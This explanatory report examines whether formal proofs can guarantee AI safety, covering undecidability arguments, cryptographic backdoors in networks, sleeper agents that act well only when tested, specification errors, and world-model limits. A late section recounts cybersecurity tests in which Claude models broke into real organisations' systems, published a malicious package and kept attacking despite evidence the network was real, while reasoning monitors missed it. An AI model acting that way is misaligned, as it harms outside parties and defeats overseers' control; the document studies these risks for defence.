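ARC looks for alternatives to proof because it expects proofs about large networks to be unworkable. Other researchers make the stronger claim that the proof people need is impossible in principle for a sufficiently capable AI. They rely mainly on theorems about the limits of proof and computation that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and other logicians published between 1931 and 1953. Nobody disputes the theorems, but it is much less clear that they apply to the systems people would want to build.

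### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

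In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Never harming a human is one such behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as its length.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these theorems to an AI far more intelligent than any person. They imagine a control program that lets the AI act only if it will do no harm. The control program needs a procedure that takes any program R and any description D of the state of the world, and decides whether running R on D will harm humans. To show that no such procedure exists, they construct a program with two steps:

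1. Run some program T on some input I.
2. Harm humans.

This program does harm exactly when T stops. A procedure that could determine whether each program of this kind does harm would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to run any program.

The proof treats harm as a single labelled operation, so a guard could contain the program by blocking that operation, without predicting anything. Real harm has no label, and recognising it is a serious problem, but it is a problem of writing a specification and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

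### One method for all programs or a proof about one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can choose to build programs that are easy to verify. The response also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program too, but people choose what to work on for reasons.

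Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the halting problem doesn't prevent people from predicting whether some programs halt, and that formal verification has worked for restricted classes of programs, such as train scheduling. But they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for hard problems like epidemics and climate change. They use the busy beaver problem to show how difficult even small programs can be. The problem is to find the machine with a given number of internal states that writes the most symbols before stopping. In 2021 nobody knew the answer for five states, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is undecidable, so no single method will settle every larger case.

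Rice's theorem also assumes that the method must always answer yes or no. A sound verifier may answer "don't know", so it can err only by failing to approve safe programs. It therefore doesn't follow that people must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when they judge whether a machine is harmful, as Alfonseca and colleagues conclude. Programmers already work this way in languages such as Coq, an example given in a comment on the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*. Any program that passes the automatic checks in these languages is certain to halt. The checks also reject some programs that would halt, and programmers rewrite those.

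A sound verifier can't approve every harmless program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verifier approves it. A sound verifier can't approve this model, because the approval would be false. If the verifier answers "don't know" and the model misbehaves only when approved, the model never misbehaves. Anyone who knows the verifier is sound can see this, but the verifier can't certify it.

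Gödel's theorems lead to a similar example. Suppose a program works through every possible proof in standard mathematics, and emails the customer database to a stranger if it ever finds a contradiction. If standard mathematics is consistent, the program never sends anything. But a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so standard mathematics can't prove that the program is safe. Systems without the needed proof therefore exist, but these examples have no practical use, and the theorems give little reason to expect that an email assistant or an aircraft controller would lack such a proof.

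Several recent papers overlook this difference between some systems and all systems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But an ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and its calculator app is still predictable.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a different mistake. Let x be a record of what an AI system received and did, let P(x) mean that its behaviour complied with a policy, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that, for any fixed proof system and any large enough n, no statement of this form has a proof:

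$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all complex behaviour that complies with a policy. The obstacle is proving that the behaviour is complex. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that proof systems can't establish high complexity for any string, whether or not it has anything to do with safety. Proving compliance can be very easy. If the policy limits a car to 50 kilometres an hour and the car chose 30, one comparison proves that it complied, however complicated the camera images in the record are.

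### Finite networks and unbounded agents

A language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its prompts has finitely many possible inputs. Any question about its outputs is therefore decidable in principle, because a computer could try every prompt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes an ambitious impossibility argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, but accepts that certifying a single fixed, finite system is decidable. In practice, no computer could try every prompt, because there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them.

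If texts can be any length, the answer depends on how precisely the model calculates. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether there is a text that makes a given transformer output "accept". For an idealised transformer that calculates with unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide this in every case, and the same is true if the number of digits grows slowly with the length of the text. The problem becomes decidable when every number has a fixed number of bits, as on a real computer. The model then has only finitely many ways to represent a word's position, so these representations eventually repeat.

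For networks that use smooth curves such as tanh instead of ReLU, nobody knows whether verification in exact arithmetic is decidable. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that this question is equivalent to an open problem about real numbers and exponentials. On actual hardware, the networks use finite-precision numbers, so verification is decidable, though most verifiers analyze the exact version.

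An AI agent combines a model with memory, tools and a loop that calls the model repeatedly. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its steps. They also prove that an agent built from such transformers, with simple tools and unlimited memory, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Rice's theorem therefore applies to agents as a class.

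Suppose a customer asks the email assistant to run a script and send another customer's record when the script finishes. If the assistant complies, it breaks the rule if and only if the script finishes. No method can predict for every script whether it will finish. But if the assistant has no permission to send the record, it keeps the rule whatever the script does, so the company doesn't need a prediction.

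A real agent's memory is finite, so strictly speaking it is decidable too, but it has far too many states to search.

### Systems that must halt

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude that safety should come from a system's design. Developers would start with components that provably have the required property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Ordinary neural networks are already guaranteed by their design to finish running, because they have a finite number of layers and each layer takes a fixed amount of computation.

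Loops can break this guarantee. A language model keeps writing until it produces an end token, which may never happen. The surrounding software therefore limits how much the model can write, but an agent adds another loop outside that limit. Some developers also insert the word "Wait" when a model would otherwise stop reasoning, to make it reason longer.

As a remedy, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state, which no input can make it leave. They suggest having about 32 final states, so that experts can examine each one, and about 2⁸⁰ possible states in total instead of 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need 38 million years to check them all. At 10¹⁸ a second, which the largest supercomputers might reach for very simple states, it would need two weeks. But a system with 2⁸⁰ possible states has only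 80 bits of memory, far too little for a useful language model.

They also suggest giving the system a reward that falls the longer it runs, so that stopping eventually becomes its best option. This is weaker than a counter, which stops any system, because it works only if the system pursues the reward as written.

As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned. Halting makes questions about its behaviour decidable, but the answer may be that it violates its constraints, or may take too long to compute. An email assistant could disclose a record in its first second. If it leaves notes for its next run, the runs together form one long computation, so a limit on each run doesn't limit the total.

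Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee for one finite machine isn't enough, because an AI that improves itself may end up running on any hardware. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. But particular statements about infinitely many finite cases often have proofs. For example, the Dafny proof about Tegmark and Liu's addition program covers numbers of every length.

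### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main argument concerns AI systems that change their own code. If a fixed rule for rewriting programs makes at least some safe programs unsafe, then, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewriting will change its safety. Gumbau Mezquita proves this by applying Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

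A small example shows that this inference is mistaken. Suppose that a program is safe if it always replies and never replies with a negative number. The first version answers every question with 1. To make the next version, the rule runs the current one on two fixed test questions. If the answers agree, the new version always gives that answer plus one. If they differ, the new version never replies. This rule makes many safe programs unsafe, including one that repeats whatever number it receives, so the theorem applies. But starting from the first version, successive versions answer 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each version computes something different, yet a two-line proof shows that they are all safe.

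A developer could let a system adopt a new version only if a separate checker accepts a proof that the new version meets the specification and leaves the checker in place. If the first version is safe, all its successors are too. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it means the checker will sometimes have to reject safe improvements, and nobody knows how many useful ones it would reject.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI system supervising another must be as general as the system it supervises, because a weaker supervisor would see only part of the stronger system's behaviour. On this argument, each supervisor would need a supervisor of its own. This is a reasonable worry about supervisors that watch behaviour, but a proof checker reads only the proof and can be far simpler than the system that wrote it.

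The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" for limits of this kind in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). Yampolskiy argues, in part, that any verifier, whether a person or a program, may contain errors, so it needs checking by another verifier, which may also contain errors, and so on. Nobody can therefore be absolutely certain of a proof, but some proofs are less doubtful than others. A short checker that many people have read, and whose results agree with those of independently written checkers, is much less likely to be wrong than a verifier with a hundred thousand lines of code.

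In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that powerful AI can't be contained, but notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove this only for arbitrary programs. The rest of his case relies largely on researchers' opinions that confinement tends to fail. Those opinions may well be right about the leaks and human mistakes that occur in practice, but they don't prove that containment is impossible.

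### Hidden triggers

Cryptography provides a stronger argument, because it applies to ordinary networks with fixed weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key reverse the decision by changing a few details of an application.

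They prove two main results. The first covers any classifier, but assumes that the bank can only send it inputs and see the answers. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. This result depends on the security of digital signatures, which the internet also relies on. The second lets the bank see all the weights and the training data, but covers only certain simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. For these methods, no efficient algorithm can tell an altered network from an honestly trained one, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

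The second kind of result limits what verifiers can certify. Suppose that an honest training method produces networks whose decisions are never reversed by small changes to the input, and that someone can plant undetectable triggers in networks of this type. If an efficient verifier certified 60% of the honest networks as free of triggers, it would also certify about 60% of the altered ones, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart. Certifying the altered networks would make it unsound. Any sound and efficient verifier that examines only the finished network must therefore certify almost none of these networks, including the honest ones.

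Conversely, if a verifier can efficiently prove that most networks from some training method are robust, nobody can plant an undetectable trigger of this kind in them, because the proof would fail for any network containing one. Certified training therefore also defends against these triggers, though so far only for local robustness on fairly small networks.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss other defences that don't require finding the trigger. A company could prove that it trained the network correctly, using random numbers that the customer helped to choose. The proof takes more computation than the training itself, and it doesn't help when the customer also relies on the company to decide how to train. Adding noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, can disable a trigger if the customer knows how much the attacker will change an input. Training the network a little further is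 unreliable because some triggers can survive it.

Not every attacker can plant a trigger of this kind. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the trigger depended on a simple secret, and both stayed at chance when the secret was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to obtain. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, such as a dishonest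 developer.

### Can observation settle what a network has learned?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in 2024 that nobody can reliably interpret a large language model or align it with human values. He adapts an old puzzle about evidence. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, but this would also be true if emeralds were green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Likewise, any record of an assistant's good behaviour is consistent with infinitely many patterns in which it misbehaves later. Arvan concludes in his Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, that people can't know whether a model has misinterpreted its goals until it misbehaves, and that safety tests give only an illusion of safety.

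Arvan is right that observations alone never logically exclude such patterns, but evidence can make them very unlikely, as it does for emeralds, bridges and other people. If the possibility of an exception made testing worthless, nobody would have good reason to trust anything they had tested. The worry is more serious for AI, because some sleeper agents misbehave only when the prompt mentions a particular year, and a capable model, unlike an emerald, might detect a test and behave well only during it.

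The argument depends on the premise that language models are so complex that researchers have to learn what they do mainly by observing them. A proof doesn't rely on observation, because the weights and the rules of arithmetic fix a network's output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. If a verifier proved that a network follows a rule for all inputs in a set that includes every possible date, the network couldn't start breaking the rule in 2030. Someone could still doubt that the computer will keep following its specification, but that doubt applies to every machine.

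Arvan's argument works better against interpretations of a network's internal numbers. A probe may be detecting something that has merely accompanied lying so far, no matter how many known lies it has flagged, and a proof about the probe's output can't rule this out.

### What AI mathematicians can change

In November 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. In the same month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers, cannot be computed with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Both proofs have versions that the proof checker Lean can check.

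These results greatly weaken one reason for pessimism about verification, which is that finding difficult proofs takes too much expert labour. If a useful property of a network has a proof of manageable length, AI systems may well find the proof. If the property is false, they may find a counterexample, which is also valuable.

Even the best search can't find a proof shorter than the shortest one that exists. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line and concerns numbers with a great deal of structure. A network with a trillion weights takes about two terabytes just to write down, and much of its structure may be accidental. Even short statements can need enormous proofs if nobody finds a pattern to exploit. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that, however people colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, three numbers of the same colour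 will satisfy a² + b² = c². There are about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. Somebody may still find a short proof of that result, but some true statements about networks provably have none.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer with fixed precision accepts any text at all. Accepting a text could represent producing a forbidden output in response to it. The paper proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Some of those problems provably can't be solved with much less memory.

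This also means that some proofs must be long. Suppose that every transformer without a trigger had a quickly checkable proof that it has none, and that the proof's length grew only as a fixed power of the transformer's size. A computer could then try every proof up to that length, reusing the same memory each time, and solve the problem with far less memory than it requires. So in any system whose proofs can be checked quickly, some transformers without triggers have no short proof of that fact. Unlike the argument from NP-completeness, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

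This argument depends on allowing texts of any length. In the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues construct, the length of the shortest trigger can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N measures the transformer's size. For N = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens, far more than any real model could read. With a realistic limit on length, the case against short proofs depends on the conjecture that NP and coNP differ. Both arguments concern the worst transformers, and nobody has shown that the ones developers train are among them.

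Sometimes a short proof exists but no efficient search can find it. If a network contains the kind of trigger that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, a single pair of inputs proves it is there, and someone with the key can produce that pair immediately. Without the key, an AI mathematician would have to break the underlying cryptography. It might succeed, since AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 and other assumptions about hard problems could be false too. But if the assumptions behind these triggers were false, many of the codes and signatures that protect computers would also be at risk.

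An AI mathematician may achieve more by changing the system than by searching longer for a proof about the original. The functions f and g in the worked example of verification always give the same output, but simple interval arithmetic proves the required limit only for g. An AI could look for networks like g, or write ordinary software together with its proof. This would avoid many of the obstacles in this section, because a developer needs only one useful system for which the proof can be found. Nobody yet knows whether such a proof can be found for any system as capable as a large language model.

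## Does a proof still hold when the system acts in the world?

Suppose that a developer did find a proof for a highly capable AI system, and that it contained no errors. It would establish a statement of the form

$$M \Rightarrow \varphi$$

The proof shows that if the world behaves as the world model M describes, the system satisfies the specification φ. People could still be harmed if φ doesn't express what they meant or if M is false. Checking the proof again would not reveal either mistake.

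### Why "no harm" is hard to define

An obvious rule for an AI system is that it must never harm anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this rule needs formal definitions of both harm and causation. One of them, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, has helped develop both.

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose the email assistant sends a customer's record to a stranger, and a careless employee would have sent it five minutes later if the assistant hadn't. The record would have leaked without the assistant, so by this test the assistant didn't cause the leak. Halpern's definition avoids this result by allowing the test to hold some of the actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed the fact that the employee sent nothing, the record would not have leaked without the assistant, so the assistant caused the leak.

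In 2022 Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern used this idea to define harm. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some default, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. To apply the definition, someone has to supply a causal model, a value for each outcome and the default. Suppose a shop's chatbot sells a customer a phone plan without mentioning a cheaper one. The chatbot has harmed the customer if the default is that sales staff mention cheaper plans, but not if the default is that customers look for themselves. The mathematics works equally well with either default, so people have to choose one on other grounds.

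Developers can write the specification in terms of something easier to measure than harm, such as the number of complaints. This works as long as complaints rise and fall with harm, but a system that is good at planning may find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm, for example by making the complaint form hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also discuss learning the specification from people's choices, but the same choices usually fit several preferences. A traveller who always takes the cheaper flight may care about money or may dislike the other airline.

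### Rules that lose their meaning in translation

Even a precise rule can go wrong when someone writes it in logic. Suppose the company decides that the assistant must not send records until a manager approves. Linear temporal logic, a common language for rules about sequences of events, has an operator U for "until", which gives

$$\lnot\,\mathrm{send}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \mathrm{approve}$$

This means that the assistant sends nothing until a manager approves, and that a manager does approve at some point. The formula differs from the intended rule in two ways, though it looks like a faithful translation. If a manager approves one record on Monday morning, the formula is satisfied from then on, so the assistant could send strangers the whole database that afternoon and a sound verifier would still report that it had followed the rule. And if no manager ever approved anything, the assistant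 would violate the formula even by sending nothing. A better version requires that, whenever the assistant sends a record to someone, a manager has already approved sending that record to that person.

Language models now do much of this translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for AI agents. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated plain descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning programs use to represent situations, actions and goals. Its output was valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%. A 2023 tool for translating into temporal logic got the meaning right in 44.4% to 86.11% of cases, depending on how it handled ambiguous wording. Software rejects invalid formulas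 immediately, but a valid formula with the wrong meaning can pass every later check.

Dantas and colleagues rate their evidence for the planning figures as very uncertain because it comes from one benchmark. The models are also old now, and newer ones do better, at least on easier versions of the task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a finished description of a planning problem and asked them to translate only the goal. The models handled 92% to 96% of 90 goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the terms provided, and the right answer was to say so, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of those 45. These errors are worrying because the user receives a valid formula that doesn't express the intended goal.

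Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, set a harder task, in which an AI agent writes the whole planning problem and revises it after running checks. The resulting plans worked in a simulator for 95 of 106 problems, compared with at most 48 for earlier methods of this kind. But a plan can work even if the formal problem omits a rule, as long as the plan happens not to break that rule. Laule and colleagues do not claim that the formal problems match the originals in meaning.

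Part of the difficulty is connecting the words of a rule to the system it governs. For the email assistant, "outsider" might mean anyone without a company address, but then a contractor with a company address would count as an insider. *GinSign* (2025) reports that earlier translators got the logical structure of temporal rules right 95% to 100% of the time, but when the terms also had to refer to the right parts of a system, one of these translators scored between 38.8% and 73.6%. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also tests translation in context. Its system produced valid formulas 93.7% of the time but the right meaning only 27.8% of the time.

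A model that sees the program it is checking may also write a specification that fits the program's mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models written requirements together with programs, 903 of which were wrong. Some of the wrong programs passed verification because the models had written specifications that were too weak or that repeated the program's error. For example, a program that should return the largest number in a list but always returns the first would satisfy the specification "returns a number from the list". Having a model reason informally about the program in ordinary language was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

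Several checks can catch such errors. *FCP* (2026), a method for checking whether a verified specification means what the user asked for, includes tests for vacuity, where a rule holds only because its condition never arises. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had models explain each formula in plain language so that people who can't read logic could judge it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two candidate specifications give different results. For the approval rule, the system could ask whether Monday's approval should also cover Tuesday's records, a question most managers could answer immediately. None of these checks is a proof, because what the managers want is not a formula.

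### Dickson's case against modelling the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof with the right specification may still fail to protect anyone because its world model is wrong. In Dickson's view, proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Dickson therefore expects guarantees only about rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the world, and only over short periods.

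One of Dickson's examples is the Mars rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal bugs would not make the lander's software fail. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

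Biology is much harder to model. Dickson considers what it would take to prove that a DNA synthesis machine never produces anything harmful. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was close to the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus's effects may take years to appear. Even a perfect simulation would need data on the body's starting state. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that researchers recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and that nobody really knows what it does.

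For a chatbot, the relevant part of the world includes whoever reads its answers. A developer who wants to prove that a reply won't spread misinformation can't know whether the reader will post it online or use it in a political speech. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so the content alone doesn't determine whether people will be misled.

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but not to help with modelling and specification soon enough. AI systems have since become extremely good at mathematics, so modelling and specification now account for more of the remaining difficulty.

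One commenter objected that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than most advocates make. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and such a machine can compare an order with a list of known sequences without simulating a human body. The objection is fair, but the narrower proof doesn't cover a new virus designed to differ from every sequence on the list.

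### Can a proof allow for an inaccurate model?

Advocates don't need the model to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to over-approximate where possible, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. For a car travelling at speed v, the braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where μ measures the road's grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The engineers don't need to know μ for every road. If they assume only that it is at least 0.3, they can prove that a car at 50 kilometres an hour stops within 33 metres of braking. On a road with better grip, it simply stops sooner. But μ can be 0.1 on ice, where the same car needs 98 metres. If the model has to include ice, the car may go no faster than about 29 kilometres an hour to stop within 33 metres. More cautious models make the proof more reliable but the system less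 useful.

Nobody can model people accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a set of possible behaviours. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set, without predicting which one will occur. This works when the system can keep to its rule whatever people do, as when a mail server refuses to release a record. It doesn't work for a chatbot that must never contribute to harm, because the set includes a reader who misuses almost any useful answer, so only a chatbot that tells people nothing would pass.

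A proof can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With one step a second and ε at one in a million, this gives 92% for a day but only 7% for 30 days. The calculation also requires a value for ε, which engineers can estimate for familiar roads but not for situations that have never occurred. An intelligent opponent would also try to create the conditions in which the model fails.

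Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a planner only needs a model that is accurate along one route to its goal, while a verifier needs one that covers every route the system might take. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If the engineers have written down that μ is at least 0.3, someone else can point out that this may not hold on ice.

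A computer can then check the assumptions while the system runs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether conditions still match the model and, if they don't, switch to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. A car that detects its wheels slipping could slow down or pull over. This only works if the monitor notices the change early enough and a safe action is still available. A car can usually stop, but some actions, such as an assistant sending an email, can't be undone.

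Omohundro replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. Another commenter objected that someone who knew only those laws could not work out in detail how water freezes under pressure. But a proof doesn't always need a detailed prediction. For a weight on a spring without friction, the total energy E never changes, so the weight can never move further from its resting position than

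$$\sqrt{2E/k}$$

where k is the stiffness of the spring. This limit holds forever, and nobody has to simulate the motion. Nobody has found a comparable law for a large neural network or for the people who use one.

Engineers build bridges with great confidence by following established rules. An AI could design a bridge and prove in Lean that its design follows those rules. The proof would be valuable, but people would then be trusting the rules rather than the design, and engineers have tested those rules on real materials and bridges. People have no comparable experience with very capable AI systems.

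### The tests that were connected to the internet

Dickson's last objection is that a proof may describe a different machine from the one people are using. A buyer can't easily confirm that every wire and transistor matches the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that any guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

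Something similar happened in 2026 during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

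In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public website that supplies most software written in the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

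Nobody had claimed a formal proof that these tests were safe, but one is easy to imagine. If no traffic can leave the test network, nothing the model does there can damage an outside computer. This reasoning is valid for any model, however capable or badly behaved. A verifier could have certified every step, and the guarantee would still have failed because traffic could leave. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, which suggests that the if-then statement was sound and only its assumption was false.

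The error also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which took place in January, until August, and an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A run-time monitor might have caught the problem within minutes. A small program inside the test network could keep trying to reach well-known outside addresses and stop the test if it reached one. That would prove the assumption false, but the program could still miss an open route it didn't try.

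Such a monitor shouldn't depend on the model's account of its situation. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed this case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The model's restraint wasn't a reliable second defence either. When researchers replayed the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

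### Which constraints can people state exactly today?

In the debate over Dickson's post, a commenter noted that programmers can state and prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. The commenter contrasted this with the property that nothing the program sends over the internet ever triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. Stating that second property exactly would require describing every other system the program might reach, including flaws that nobody has discovered.

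Many rules fall between these two, because people can state part of what they want:

| What people want | What they can state exactly | What the exact rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised people can log in | No sequence of inputs opens the system without valid credentials | Stolen passwords |
| An AI chip works only where it is allowed to | The chip stops outside given coordinates | False location signals |
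| A DNA machine makes nothing dangerous | It rejects every sequence on a given list | Dangerous sequences that aren't on the list |
| A car doesn't hit anyone | It keeps a given distance from every object its sensors report | Objects the sensors miss |
| A chatbot gives no harmful advice | Nothing that is generally accepted | |

People can state exact rules about things the machine itself controls or measures, such as commands, times, addresses and distances, but they can't state a rule exactly if it depends on what words mean, what other people do later or what the system believes.

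A rule is sometimes easier to specify at a different level of description. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of its image classifier. They also describe specifications that use a trained network to decide whether a term such as "pedestrian" applies. Such specifications can express many more rules, but the proof then applies to whatever the network labels a pedestrian.

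For the email assistant, the company can state exactly the requirement that its mail server send messages only to addresses on an approved list, but not yet the requirement that no message disclose anything a customer would want to keep private.

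## Can constraints be guaranteed without knowing how the system reasons?

A mail server that sends messages only to approved addresses keeps to that rule however the AI email assistant using it reasons. If people can get similar guarantees for the other rules they care about, a proof doesn't have to describe the system's reasoning. Engineers can check each action before it happens, require a proof with each piece of work, or replace the neural network with a program they can verify.

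### Checking every action

A shield receives the current situation s and the action a that the network proposes. Engineers define in advance a set Safe(s) of acceptable actions and choose a backup action b(s) from it. The shield then applies one rule:

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \mathrm{Safe}(s) \\ b(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Either way, the executed action belongs to Safe(s). The argument doesn't depend on how the network chose a, so it holds for a network with a trillion parameters and for one that is trying to break the rule.

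The hard part is defining Safe(s). If a car's shield blocked only actions that would cause a collision within the next tenth of a second, it would act too late, because braking would no longer help. The shield also has to preserve a way out. Using the formula for braking distance, it can require that after every action the car could still stop before the nearest obstacle:

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \le \text{distance to the obstacle}$$

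The proof is by induction. The car starts with enough room to stop, every action the shield allows leaves enough room, and braking is always available. The car therefore never hits a stationary obstacle that its sensors report in time, provided the road has at least the assumed grip. For rules like this one, a proof does not need to cover the system's reasoning.

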